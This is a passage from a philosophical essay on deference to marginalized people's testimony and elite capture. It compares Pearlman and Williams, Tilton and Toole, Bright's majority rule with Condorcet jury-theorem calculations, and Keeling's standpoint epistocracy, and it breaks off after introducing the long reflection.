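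## Is there still a duty to defer, or only to give testimony special weight?

Pearlman and Williams would object to the administrator who cites elite capture to avoid paying for doors. In *Why You Ought to Defer* (2022), they argue that people have a duty to defer to members of marginalized groups who testify about their own marginalized experience. Critics who share much of their outlook reply that listeners should give such testimony special weight but keep thinking for themselves. The difference matters for elite capture because a listener who keeps thinking might notice that a speaker doesn't know what the rest of the group knows.

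### The mermaid on the restroom door

A well-meaning cisgender restaurant owner puts up an all-gender restroom sign that shows a mermaid, an alien, or a person with two heads. A non-binary customer tells her that such signs are harmful and that she should take hers down, but doesn't explain why. Pearlman and Williams think the owner ought to believe the customer and change the sign. They call this a prima facie duty, meaning a real duty that stronger considerations can override.

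Pearlman and Williams distinguish believing from acting. The owner defers epistemically if she believes the customer because she trusts them. She defers in action if she does what the customer asks, whatever she believes. People often do only one of these. Someone may sincerely accept an activist's advice to challenge racist remarks at holiday dinners, then let a 90-year-old grandmother's comment pass. Or a friend who once lied about a related matter may confide that a teacher molested her in high school. Pearlman and Williams think her earlier lie is a reason not to believe her outright, but that one should still comfort her and warn her if a movie contains sexual violence.

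On their account, the owner has good reason to believe the customer if she justifiably thinks the customer knows more about the matter than she does, she has no good reason to doubt the claim, and she ought to trust the customer about it. The customer doesn't have to be a full expert. If a passenger falls ill on a plane with no doctor aboard, a flight attendant can reasonably follow a veterinarian's instructions.

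So far this shows only that deferring is reasonable. Pearlman and Williams base the duty to defer on respect. An owner who dismisses the customer fails to recognize either what the customer knows or that the customer can make moral claims on her. Dominant groups have long done both, which makes each new instance worse.

In the Georgetown dissertation *With All Due Deference*, Ward also compares marginalized people to medical experts, crediting some of them with expertise in such things as survival strategies and social scripts. The comparison is weakest on elite capture, because nobody examines spokespeople the way medical schools and licensing boards examine doctors before patients have to trust them. Listeners have to judge a spokesperson by what they can see, which is often little more than an identity.

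The case for acting on testimony is stronger than the case for believing it, at least for restroom signs. An owner who has only just heard of non-binary people may not know whether the customer is right that her mermaid sign hurts them, but she can take it down anyway. She loses only a joke if the customer is wrong, so even a modest chance that the change will stop hurting people makes it worthwhile. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to a campaign that can make only one demand. If it gives up cheaper bus fares to ask for scholarships and its advisers were wrong, the loss is much greater.

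### When the speaker is unlike the people spoken for

Pearlman and Williams allow several defeaters, or considerations that cancel the duty in a particular case. If the testimony conflicts with a consensus in the speaker's group, the listener should at least suspend belief. If two equally trustworthy members disagree, the listener has no duty to defer to either. Internalized oppression can also distort testimony, as when a gay man says that his attraction to men is wicked. But trauma alone does not cancel the duty. If it did, listeners could dismiss most of what refugees say about war.

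Their direct reply to Táíwò comes close to adding "this speaker is unlike the people spoken for" to the list. They imagine a class-privileged Black colleague who describes the discrimination she has met in powerful institutions. They say listeners should believe her about that discrimination but should not take her experience as representative of all Black people.

A speaker's unlikeness to the rest of her group could work as a defeater, but only if the difference would probably change the answer. Every speaker differs from her group in countless ways, so if any difference were enough, nobody would ever have to believe a marginalized person. A professor's salary matters little when the question is whether security guards follow Black shoppers, but it may well matter when a movement must choose between scholarships and bus fares.

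Even then, the listener has to know about the difference. Class and schooling are often hard to see, and asking can be intrusive. The kind of trust that Pearlman and Williams recommend makes her less likely to find out. They agree with the philosopher Berislav Marušić that trust stops inquiry and precludes doubt, so a listener who defers does not collect other opinions as a check. Yet they also say that listeners have a duty to seek out testimony from differently placed members of marginalized groups. They reconcile the two by allowing curiosity as long as the listener isn't trying to undermine what she has heard. But a consensus can defeat testimony only if the listener discovers it, and the surest way to discover it is the kind of checking they rule out.

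Their expertise condition also compares the speaker with the listener, but the comparison with the people concerned matters more. Táíwò may have known slightly more than Helen about redlined neighborhoods, and on a literal reading that would meet the condition. Such a low bar makes sense when nobody better informed can be reached, as when a flight attendant relies on a veterinarian because there is no doctor on board. But a journalist can usually visit the neighborhood and talk to the people who live there.

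Pearlman and Williams also reply that their duty covers only testimony about the speaker's own experience. This answers part of the objection, because listeners who believe the professor only about what has happened to her will not mistake her wishes for everyone else's.

But their own example goes beyond that limit. "Your sign hurts me" reports an experience, while "Such signs are harmful, so take yours down" also makes a claim about other non-binary people, some of whom might like the mermaid. Institutions usually want to know about more than one person's experience. A college deciding what to build wants to know what its disabled students need, and a duty to defer only about personal experience doesn't settle that question.

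Selection can also mislead listeners when every account they hear is true. In the earlier example, 100 well-placed members of a group and 9 others got into the room. Suppose each describes the worst injustice she has suffered, usually a lost promotion for the well placed and an eviction for the others. Listeners will hear about promotions roughly ten times as often as evictions, though nine-tenths of the group is not well placed. If they believe every account, they will probably still spend their time on promotions.

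So Táíwò's complaint about attention still applies after the restriction to personal experience. Pearlman and Williams concede that their account does not cover how the room is constructed. The duty to seek out other members of the group would help most, but they say little about how far a listener has to go to fulfill it.

### A prisoner's complaint about eggs

Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, extends the duty to philosophers at work, even though it might seem that philosophers should take nothing on trust. In the summer of 2022, Chamberlain and a colleague taught a ten-week philosophy course in a men's prison in South East England. When a prisoner whom Chamberlain calls Nick said that he had never been offered a boiled egg in several years there, and that this was a real injustice, Chamberlain believed him.

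Chamberlain still can't fully explain the injustice. The kitchen may have had sensible reasons, since boiling eggs safely for so many people could be hard. But a small deprivation can humiliate someone who has already lost control of most of his life, and a person who has never been in that position is badly placed to judge how humiliating it is. A philosopher who waited for a convincing argument before believing Nick might never learn that there was an injustice to explain.

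Chamberlain therefore disagrees with Pearlman and Williams, who think marginalized people can generally give reasons for their testimony, though they may not have the time or the wish to. Chamberlain thinks they often can't, because people in general often feel that something is wrong before they can say why. Miranda Fricker's example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women struggled to understand what was happening to them and to complain about it. Women from various walks of life worked out the idea together, starting by trusting one another's sense that something was wrong.

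Chamberlain recommends a practice milder than the word "defer" suggests. Philosophers should join long-term programs with marginalized people, start by trusting that the injustices they describe exist, and then examine those injustices together. Sometimes the trust will turn out to be misplaced. Pearlman and Williams, by contrast, let trust settle the matter unless new information turns up.

Chamberlain's example also avoids most of the selection problem. Prisoners are among the people Táíwò says are missing from the usual rooms, and Chamberlain went to them. Men who sign up for ten weeks of philosophy are probably not typical prisoners, but that hardly matters when the complaint is about food every prisoner had to eat. It would matter more if the question were how to divide the prison's education budget.

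Chamberlain assumes that anyone who can identify the relevantly marginalized people can also identify the people with relevant expertise. This is fairly safe for prisoners, because all of them have experience of prison. It is much less safe for a group such as Black Americans when the subject is poor neighborhoods, because many Black Americans have never lived in one. Deference is therefore easier to defend when belonging to the group means having had the experience in question.

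### Did Táíwò attack a distorted notion of deference?

*Expanding Norms of Epistemic Deference in Standpoint Epistemology*, a talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2025 conference, argued that complacency and the reinforcement of oppressive systems are flaws in Táíwò's conception of deference, and that deference itself need not have them. The abstract defines epistemic deference as a rational appeal to someone whose authority comes from established expertise, experience, access to evidence and dependable systems of knowledge. Táíwò instead describes a practice in which people award authority based on superficial markers of identity.

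Táíwò could accept most of this. He was criticizing the practice of giving authority to whoever fits a social category, "regardless of what they actually do or do not know." Philosophers may use "deference" for a better practice, but that doesn't make the one he described any less common. The reply does succeed against readers who conclude from his essay that nobody should ever defer to a marginalized person, which he never claimed.

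The better definition is also hard to apply, because listeners can't observe a stranger's experience and so rely on markers. If they look instead for established expertise, and judge it by degrees and job titles, they will find it mostly among the best-placed members of the group.

The abstract ends with deference beyond elite spaces, which the speaker finds indispensable as long as privileged standpoints are rooted in experience. This fits the selection argument quite well. A newcomer who asks her neighbors which landlord returns deposits is also deferring, but her neighbors didn't have to be admitted to a university before they could talk to her.

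### What habitual deference does to the listener

Tilton and Toole think that calls for deference wrongly assume that socially dominant people cannot overcome serious ignorance about other people's oppression, however hard they try. Tilton and Toole call this assumption the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. If it were true, outsiders could learn about that oppression only through pure deference.

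Tilton and Toole read Pearlman and Williams as calling for pure deference, but Pearlman and Williams describe their own cases as impure. Pearlman and Williams use Sarah McGrath's term differently, reserving "pure" for cases where speaker and listener already share all the relevant non-moral information. A scooter user knows which buildings have steps, and a listener could find that out. But Pearlman and Williams also hold that outsiders can't fully understand the moral reasons behind such testimony, because they can't have the experiences. This gives Tilton and Toole some basis for their reading. Still, the duty to defer would survive if that claim about outsiders were false, because it requires only that the customer currently know more about the sign than the owner does.

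Tilton argues against the thesis by comparing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller argued in her 1975 book that rape was a means of social control and not just random violence. She also relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as Angela Davis later pointed out. Yet Gerda Lerner had already attacked this myth in 1972 and connected it to the myth of the "bad" Black woman. If whiteness had made the truth inaccessible to Brownmiller, it should have done the same to Lerner.

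Tilton thinks marginalization gives people better evidence, a motive to use it, and a sense of friction between the stereotypes of their group and what they know of themselves. All of this helps them create a standpoint, which others can then achieve by reading what marginalized people have written, talking with them and questioning their own assumptions. Standpoints come in degrees, so a man who does some of this work will tend to understand more than one who does none. Lerner's account fits this, since she wrote that Black women had seen the connection between the two myths early and clearly.

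Readers risk overconfidence. Tilton takes seriously Mariana Ortega's warning about "loving, knowing ignorance," in which white feminists read and cite some work by women of color, sincerely admire it, and still misunderstand their lives. Tilton offers no test for who has done enough. Reading also has its own selection problem, because the members of a group who publish books are seldom its worst off.

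The pessimistic thesis would also undermine many of the spokespeople it seems to support. Tilton observes that people with several marginalized identities who become academics often gain status and money. If privilege made it impossible to understand hardships one doesn't share, their understanding would be limited too. Listeners would have to look for someone worse off, who is less likely to be in the room.

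Tilton and Toole also object that habitual deference encourages epistemic laziness, and this objection doesn't depend on the thesis. The philosopher José Medina describes epistemic laziness as a habitual lack of curiosity and connects it with arrogance, since people who think they already know have no reason to ask. Tilton and Toole argue that people who think they can't know have no reason to ask either. Deferring once does little harm, but people who defer habitually leave the work of getting things right to marginalized people, who are already overburdened, and never learn to look for evidence or ask good questions themselves.

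Such people also make poor allies. Suppose an employee asks the restaurant owner why she is taking down the sign, and she can say only that a customer assured her it was offensive. Pearlman and Williams discuss this scene and think her answer conveys some understanding, since the employee learns whose experience the claim is based on. They add that the owner and the employee could both read more. Tilton and Toole reply that an owner who can't defend her decision wastes whatever influence she has with people who would never listen to the customer. She is also unlikely to recognize the same attitude when it appears in something other than a sign.

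Both sides can use an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at spotting them. The women he lives with tell him that three other housemates are sexist and racist and should leave. Chamberlain thinks Peter should believe them and act on it, partly because he is more likely to understand eventually if he first accepts that they are right. But Peter also struggles to apply what people tell him to new cases, so if he only ever defers, he will need to ask again about the next housemate.

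Tilton and Toole cite Grandfathers for Yes as an example of what allies can do when they understand their position. The group of older men campaigned to repeal Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion, and Tilton and Toole credit including men with helping bring about the repeal. The group may well have reached voters whom young activists could not, but we can't tell from one successful campaign with many participants how much the grandfathers contributed.

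Their claim about laziness also lacks direct evidence, since they report no study of whether people who defer become less curious. Pearlman and Williams expect that deferring can lead people to learn more, and they compare it to a university, where philosophers trust the chemists and nobody calls them lazy. The comparison works for chemistry because a philosopher can usually ask a chemist. But managers and teachers make decisions every day that could harm someone, often with nobody to ask. The worry about a habit of deferring is more serious for them, though the size of the effect is unknown.

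### One disagreement under both rules

Tilton and Toole think listeners should give special weight to marginalized people's testimony only on topics where marginalization is relevant. Listeners who are surprised by a claim should ask why the speaker believes it. This also applies when a marginalized speaker challenges a progressive consensus, since the consensus could be wrong.

To compare the rules, suppose Elsabeth tells the college administrator that the upper floors need automatic doors, while the trustee, who also uses a wheelchair, says they don't. The administrator starts out undecided, at 50%. Giving a wheelchair user's word special weight here means multiplying the odds of whatever they claim by four. If he asks them both how they know, he learns that the trustee has never been above the ground floor, so he gives the trustee's word on this question no weight.

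| Whom the administrator hears | Duty to defer | Chance he gives to "doors are needed," without asking for reasons | The same, after asking for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsabeth only | Believe her | 80% | 80% |
| The trustee only | Believe him, unless there is already reason to doubt what he knows | 20% | 50% |
| Both | Believe Elsabeth if she clearly knows more, otherwise suspend belief | 50% | 80% |

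When the administrator hears both Elsabeth and the trustee, the rules can lead to the same answer. Pearlman and Williams allow a listener to prefer the better-informed speaker, and Elsabeth is upstairs every day. Their focus on personal experience may even remove the conflict, because the trustee is right that he himself has had no trouble getting in.

The rules differ most when only the trustee speaks. An administrator who defers ends up with a false belief because no second witness gives him reason to doubt the testimony. One who gives the testimony special weight can avoid that belief by asking questions, but he only returns to 50%, where he started. He has learned that the trustee can't tell him about the upper floors, but he still doesn't know about the doors.

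Asking questions helps less when the two speakers disagree about priorities. Suppose the college can afford either the doors or a scholarship for disabled students, and the trustee prefers the scholarship. Neither speaker is misinformed. If they seem equally trustworthy, Pearlman and Williams would have the administrator suspend belief, investigate further and use his own judgment, unless he found a consensus among those affected. Tilton and Toole would have him give both speakers special weight and examine their reasons.

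Special weight has a weakness here that deference does not. The trustee has years of practice arguing about budgets and will probably give the more polished reasons. If Chamberlain is right that people often can't explain a wrong they have correctly noticed, listeners who examine reasons may favor speakers with the education to supply them. A patient listener can allow for this by helping a speaker work out what she means, but meetings are usually too short for that.

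Special weight can correct for prejudice against a group without correcting for which members speak, so it can also magnify the effect of an unrepresentative selection. Suppose ten disabled people advise the administrator. Nine are well placed and prefer the scholarship, while one prefers the doors. If each person's word doubles the odds in favor of their preferred option, the one vote for the doors cancels one for the scholarship, and the remaining eight turn even odds into 2⁸, or 256 to 1, for the scholarship. If special weight makes each word quadruple the odds, they become 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. No real listener calculates like this, and nine people with similar lives are not independent witnesses, but extra weight generally makes listeners more confident in whatever most of the speakers say.

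Tilton and Toole partly answer this by calling for "inclusion, not deference," which means bringing excluded people into the inquiry and giving them a continuing role. They end by taking up Táíwò's invitation to build new rooms. Pearlman and Williams accept a duty to seek out other voices, which would have a similar effect if listeners took it seriously. Suppose a student who used a wheelchair left the college last year because waiting at doors made her late for too many classes. She may know better than Elsabeth how badly the doors affect people, but she no longer receives the college's surveys. Whichever rule the administrator follows, he will have to find her before he can apply it.

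## Could listeners defer to a group's majority instead of its spokespeople?

If the administrator could ask every disabled student at the college, including the one who left, he could count their answers instead of deciding whether Elsabeth or the trustee speaks for them. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright defends a general version of this idea in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024). He defines a marginalized group's standpoint on a question as the view that would win a vote of all the marginalized people the question affects. He argues that listeners ought to defer to this hypothetical majority, even if no vote is held, under conditions that he thinks real oppression often meets.

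Under Bright's proposal, listeners still defer, but to the group's majority instead of its spokespeople, which avoids the problem that Táíwò identified. In the earlier example, 66% of the group's members in the room favored scholarships over cheaper bus fares, but only 25% of the whole group did. A listener who deferred to the majority would back cheaper bus fares, whoever was in the room.

### What Bright takes from Du Bois

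The title refers to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who rejected "car-window sociology", the practice of judging a people while passing through. Bright applies the complaint to anyone who speaks for a group without studying at length what its members do and say. Bright's model of a leader is a good union representative, who finds out what the members want and argues for it even if she privately thinks they are wrong. Booker T. Washington failed this test in his Atlanta speech, because he made concessions on behalf of people he had not consulted.

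In *Democracy's Values and Ideals*, Basevich also draws a defense of democracy from Du Bois and finds two ideals in it, inclusion and innovation. Inclusion supports extending constitutional protections to excluded groups, while innovation comes from democracy's value as an experiment. A majority vote suits inclusion better than innovation, since it counts everyone but records only what they already think.

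Bright criticizes the achievement thesis, the claim that people must work for a standpoint. He worries that achieving one comes to mean agreeing "with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Suppose a survey found that most women in a town disagreed with feminist theorists about a policy. A theorist could reply that those women have not yet achieved the feminist standpoint, so their answers don't count against it. She would then have decided what the marginalized think before asking them. If Bright is right, elite capture can happen within standpoint theory, with scholars as the elite.

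Dropping the thesis also removes a difficulty that Tilton and Toole acknowledge. If a standpoint comes from effort that anyone can make, it is unclear why being marginalized matters. In Bright's version, it matters because only marginalized people get a vote.

### Why a majority might be right

A majority can deserve deference because it shows what most of the group wants or because it is evidence of which answer is correct. If the administrator asks disabled students whether they would prefer automatic doors or a scholarship, they can't collectively get the answer wrong, and a count shows what most of them want. If he asks which would keep more disabled students enrolled, they could be mistaken. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point in *Jury Theorems* about Britain's vote on leaving the European Union. Voters were asked what the country "should" do, which could mean either what they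 preferred or what was better for the country.

For questions that have a correct answer, Bright relies on a theorem that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the simplest version assumes that:

- voters choose between two options, one of which is correct whatever they think;
- each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above one half;
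- the voters' chances of being right are independent, so learning that one was right tells you nothing about the others.

Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as an odd-numbered group grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty. For *n* voters, that probability is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. With three voters who are each right with probability 0.55, all three are right about 17% of the time and exactly two are right about 41% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, barely better than one voter. But a majority of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right over 99.9% of the time.

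Deferring to a majority suits standpoint theory well, because the theory claims only that marginalized people tend to have an advantage on certain questions. If each person has a 55% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, deferring to one spokesperson is only slightly better than tossing a coin, but the majority in a large enough vote is almost certain to be right.

The same arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right with probability 0.45, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 almost never is. So Bright needs some reason to think that most members of the group are more likely to be right than wrong on the question.

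### When members make the same mistakes

A secret ballot doesn't guarantee that voters judge independently. It stops them from copying one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may still share evidence, concepts and even an overheated room, any of which can lead many of them to the same error. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical model does not fit courtrooms because jurors share the same evidence. A witness who lies convincingly misleads the whole jury, and adding jurors doesn't help.

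Suppose the evidence in circulation is fair on three quarters of questions, and each member of a group is right 60% of the time on those. On the other quarter, the evidence is misleading and each member is right 40% of the time. Each member is still right 55% of the time on average. But the majority of a large group will be right on nearly all the questions with fair evidence and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however large the group is.

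Influence from one person can do more damage. In a model by the statistician Philip Boland that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, voters start out independent, and then each has some probability *f* of adopting an opinion leader's view. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she ignores the leader and judges correctly herself, which has probability (1 − f) × p. A very large majority survives the leader's mistake only if this is above one half, so *f* must be below

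1 − 1/(2p).

When *p* is 0.55, that limit is about 9%. If one voter in five follows the leader, the majority of a very large group is right only when the leader is right.

| Situation | One voter | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 55% of the time | 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Independent, each right 45% of the time | 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Right 55% of the time on average, with shared misleading evidence | 55% | 74% | 75% |
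| Right 55% of the time at first, then one in five follows a leader | 55% | 59% | 55% |

The last row is a problem for using a vote to get around elite spokespeople. A spokesperson whom outsiders have listened to for years probably has followers in her own group too. If enough of them take their opinions from her, a poll of the group will return her opinion and make it seem to have the group's authority.

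Dietrich and Spiekermann think nobody should claim that huge groups are infallible, but they defend a more modest theorem. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones if voters are independent given their shared circumstances, and if good circumstances are at least as common as equally bad ones. The example with misleading evidence meets these conditions, and its majority of 1,001 is still much more reliable than one voter. This is enough for Bright, since a listener needs only a source that is better than the alternatives. He also doesn't treat a group's members as isolated jurors, since he draws on research about group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to one another.

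### Does loyalty to the group help or hurt?

Most psychologists and philosophers would expect a strong group identity to strengthen these correlations. In identity-protective reasoning, people interpret evidence in ways that defend an identity they care about. They examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, looking for flaws and other explanations. Men who associate meat with masculinity, for example, often respond defensively to evidence that they could be healthy without eating meat.

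According to a 2025 philosophical defense of identity-protective reasoning, marginalized people often face evidence that is skewed against them, and a bias in their own favor can partly correct for this. In the 19th century, for example, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was dangerous for women, and there was hardly any evidence to the contrary because races excluded women. A woman who weighed the evidence neutrally would probably have accepted the experts' view, while one who was determined to think well of women had a motive to question it.

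The jury arithmetic shows how valuable the correction could be. Suppose that identity-protective reasoning lowers each member's chance of being right from 60% to 56% when the evidence is fair, but raises it from 40% to 52% when the evidence is misleading. Members are still right 55% of the time on average, but the majority in a group of 1,001 is now right about 97% of the time instead of 75%, because misleading evidence no longer makes each member more likely to be wrong than right.

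These numbers are based on the assumption that loyalty pushes each member in the right direction, by about the right amount. Loyalty is also itself a common cause of members' beliefs, so when it misleads one member it will tend to mislead the others. The 2025 defense requires that people share evidence across group lines, use sound methods, and change their minds when the evidence against them becomes strong enough. It also includes a warning about elite capture, since elites can influence which beliefs people associate with an identity, and members will then defend those beliefs as if they were defending themselves. An elite who had done this would be an opinion leader whose followers were unusually unwilling to change their minds.

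### Why polling the room doesn't work

A newspaper or university that applied Bright's proposal the easy way, by taking a vote among the group members it already knows, would not get the benefit of the theorem, even if each of them judged independently.

Suppose the earlier room of 100 well-placed members and 9 others votes on whether most tenants who lose in the local eviction court lose because they missed a deadline. Few of the well-placed members have been to that court. They rely on a misleading impression from the news and are each right 45% of the time, while the rest of the group are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the 109 people in the room will be right only about 21% of the time, compared with about 96% for a majority of 109 people drawn at random from the whole group.

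Inviting more people selected in the same way makes the majority less reliable. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, the majority in the room would be right less than 1% of the time. In the theorem, the majority is reliable because the group is large and each member is more likely to be right than wrong, but the way people get into the room can exclude such people.

Even an imperfect survey can measure the group's views more accurately than listening only to the people in the room. Suppose pollsters ask the whole group about scholarships and bus fares, and the well placed are twice as likely as everyone else to answer. The well placed then make up 18% of respondents, and measured support for scholarships is 29%, compared with 25% in the whole group and 66% in the room. People in prison or without a settled address will still be hard to reach, but most of the improvement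 comes from asking people who would never have entered the room.

### Milanovich's reply

Kai Milanovich, who used Elsabeth's case to distinguish social location from standpoint, wrote partly in answer to Bright. One of Milanovich's objections is that oppression can lead most of a group to absorb false and degrading beliefs about themselves, or prejudices against another marginalized group. Milanovich cites the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's example of a woman in rural India who has come to think, after talking with her community, that her husband's beatings are a normal part of marriage. A majority of that community might well vote for this view. Bright's leader would then have to represent it, since she isn't supposed to replace the group's judgment with her own.

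Milanovich also objects that a tally doesn't explain how people came to hold their views. Standpoint theorists wanted to know which beliefs a social order produces and whom those beliefs serve. Suppose a survey found that most disabled students were ashamed to ask for help. The college would learn how common the shame was but not what caused it, and might treat it as a fixed fact about disabled people. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar wrote in 1983 that surveying women under male dominance doesn't reveal the standpoint of women, just as surveying workers under capitalism doesn't reveal the standpoint of workers.

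Milanovich thinks Bright's charge of elitism misreads the achievement thesis as a demand to accept a party line. On the classical view, a standpoint remains open to revision, and one that doesn't fit the experience of the group's members is a bad one. This is a fair account of what the theorists intended, but it doesn't quite answer Bright, because somebody still has to judge whether a standpoint fits, and scholars are well placed to become the judges.

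Bright can respond to the problem of distorted beliefs by accepting that a majority deserves no deference on a question where most members are more likely to be wrong than right, since he claims only that the right conditions often hold. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that systematic error is unstable, because a voter who discovers that she is usually wrong can reverse her judgments. This helps little in Srinivasan's case, where the woman has no reason to suspect that her belief is mistaken and everyone she asks confirms it.

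He could also ask who is in a position to overrule the majority. A scholar who says that a group's beliefs are distorted grew up in the same society, and her education may have distorted her own beliefs in other ways. Milanovich grants that nobody has an undistorted view of oppression and agrees with Bright that recognizing it takes many people. So listeners who don't defer to the majority will usually be deferring to a minority that is also fallible and has better access to publishers.

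Bright's rule limits what a leader may say to outsiders on the group's behalf, but it need not stop her from arguing with the group. The union representative, for example, can tell the members at their own meeting that a strike would be a mistake, and still take their decision to the employer if they vote to strike.

The objection about explanation is harder to meet. Bright could say that researchers can count opinions first and explain them afterwards. But discussion sometimes changes the answer as well as explaining it. Moshman and Geil reported an experiment in 1998 in which people tried to work out which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of people solve this puzzle alone. In some groups, every member began with a wrong answer, so a vote at the start would have picked a wrong one. All of these groups reached the right answer after talking it through.

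Political questions rarely have a solution that everyone recognizes once someone points it out, so discussion may help less with them. Still, the experiment supports the idea behind consciousness-raising, that people can work out together what none of them knew separately. Bright might count the votes that members would cast after a good discussion instead of the votes they would cast today. But someone would have to decide what a good discussion is and predict how it would end. The more a theorist idealizes the hypothetical voters, the more likely they are to agree with the theorist, which is the problem Bright set out to solve.

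### Minorities within the group

Bright's rule stops a well-placed tenth of a group from overriding its poorer members, but it doesn't protect a worse-off tenth from the majority. Suppose the college has 100 disabled students, 8 of whom use wheelchairs, and can afford either automatic doors or quiet rooms for exams. If the other 92 prefer the exam rooms, a college that follows the majority will choose those every time. It could truthfully say that it had deferred to its disabled students, even though Elsabeth would still be waiting in the hallway for lack of an automatic door.

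Strolovitch found that national advocacy groups neglect the issues of their worse-off members. Majority rule might give them an excuse for this neglect, because many of those issues affect only a small part of the group. The same problem divided feminists in the 1980s. White women would far outnumber Black women in a vote of all American women, so the majority could reproduce the blind spots that Patricia Hill Collins criticized.

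The theorem doesn't help here because it concerns voters who are all trying to answer the same factual question, and the 92 students may be answering a question about their own needs. They could be right about those needs without knowing how much the doors matter to the other 8.

Bright's definition allows a partial response, because only people affected by a question take part. If the question is whether the upper floors need automatic doors, perhaps only wheelchair users should vote, and they would probably say yes. If the question is how to spend the accessibility budget, all 100 students should vote, and the doors don't get funded. Whoever decides who votes can therefore decide the result. Always limiting the vote to a narrow group also brings back the worry that each difference between members creates another group with its own standpoint.

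An organization could partly protect subgroups of its members by giving them a veto over decisions that directly affect them, similar to the veto over policies that the political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed for oppressed groups. But a veto can stop a harmful decision more easily than it can win a benefit, so the wheelchair users could block the exam rooms and still not get the doors they need.

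### Who asks the question and reports the answer?

The wording of a question can also affect how likely voters are to answer it correctly. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a version of this problem raised by the philosopher David Estlund. People might judge fairly well between a road bridge and a footbridge. But if the choice is between a two-lane road bridge with plants and no street lights and any other bridge, they may reject the first option even if it is the best, because anything so specific seems unlikely to be. Dietrich and Spiekermann think Estlund overstates the problem, since it arises only when one option is much more specific than the other. An administrator who disliked the doors could easily arrange that by asking whether to install one particular model on the ninth floor or do something else for disabled students.

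With more than two options, the view with the most votes may not have a majority. Suppose 40% of a group wants scholarships, 35% wants cheaper bus fares and 25% wants more frequent buses. Scholarships get the most votes, although 60% would spend the money on buses. Bright is open to other ways of counting, such as requiring more than a simple majority, but as Milanovich points out, Bright doesn't specify how a leader should choose among them.

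A hypothetical vote leaves no ballots to recount, so listeners must rely on someone's estimate of the result. The estimate is likely to come from a leader or a researcher, both of whom are usually more advantaged than the group. Bright's demand for sustained inquiry is a partial safeguard, because a published survey lets others check the claim, as one did for Netanyahu's critics. But surveys cost money, and the poorest groups are the least able to commission their own when they think someone else's is wrong.

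### Giving the disadvantaged more power

All of these proposals leave the final decision with the listener. Keeling, in *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, considers giving political power directly to people who understand oppression. Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Its best-known current defender, Jason Brennan, would let people vote only if they passed a test of political and social scientific knowledge. He expects that if he designed the test today, those who passed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. Keeling objects that such voters would lack important knowledge about oppression and might avoid learning it. Keeling proposes testing for that knowledge instead.

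Keeling calls the result standpoint epistocracy. In its strongest form, only people with "standpoint competence" would govern. Keeling tentatively prefers a milder form, in which a "House of Epistocrats" drawn from community groups would work alongside an elected chamber. It would resemble Britain's House of Lords but have greater powers, perhaps including a veto. Keeling cites Táíwò's essay as a reason not to fill the seats with the few professional politicians who are Black women.

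Members could still hire economists when they needed them. Keeling argues that members would listen to these experts more readily than powerful people listen to the marginalized, because members have had to learn how the dominant group thinks to get by. That is plausible for everyday matters, such as how to behave in a job interview, but less so for monetary policy, which most people of any background can ignore.

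Because Keeling accepts the achievement thesis, a member of a marginalized group would qualify only if she had reflected on her experience and come to understand it. The House would need someone to judge who had done this, and that judge would decide who held power. Bright's complaint about humanities PhDs applies here with much more at stake, because a person who failed to achieve the approved standpoint would lose a seat in the legislature and not just an argument.

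Keeling suggests that such a governing body could control its own membership, or that an independent committee of community groups could, provided the committee's members had standpoint competence themselves. Either way, people who already qualify decide who else does, and nobody has certified the first of them. The people who run community groups are often more advantaged than the people they serve. If the trustee sat on the boards of two disability charities, he would have a better chance of a seat than Elsabeth, let alone the student who dropped out.

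An exam, like special weight, would favor people who can explain an injustice well over people who have only noticed it. Keeling considers an exam for voters, designed by community groups, with open-ended questions and long answers so that nobody could pass by guessing what the examiners wanted to hear. Keeling also insists that standpoint competence doesn't depend on formal education, since people can develop it through friends, podcasts or social media. But universities train people to write answers like these.

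Even a well-chosen member would change once she took her seat, because she would gain a salary and influence. Keeling anticipates this and proposes reassessing members periodically. A member who depended on the salary would then have a strong reason to learn what the assessors wanted. Unlike the union negotiator, she would not face a vote by the people she was there to help.

A lottery among people below some income line would be harder to capture, since nobody can study for it. But part of Keeling's case would not apply to it, because being poor is not the same as having standpoint competence, and officials would still decide who counted as poor. The Indonesian evidence is mildly encouraging here, since formal leaders' advantage did not come from how officials drew up the lists. But those lists were used to allocate rice and health insurance, and people would have much more reason to tamper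 with a list used to choose who could veto laws.

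## Would a long reflection that seeks out marginalized standpoints be captured?

If Keeling's House of Epistocrats went badly, its country could abolish it. The long reflection would be a much larger exercise in collective judgment, and its conclusions might be impossible to undo. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose that humanity make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out its values before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Organizers who took standpoint epistemology seriously would seek out marginalized people's views, and would then face the college's problem of whom to call.

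### Who would take part?

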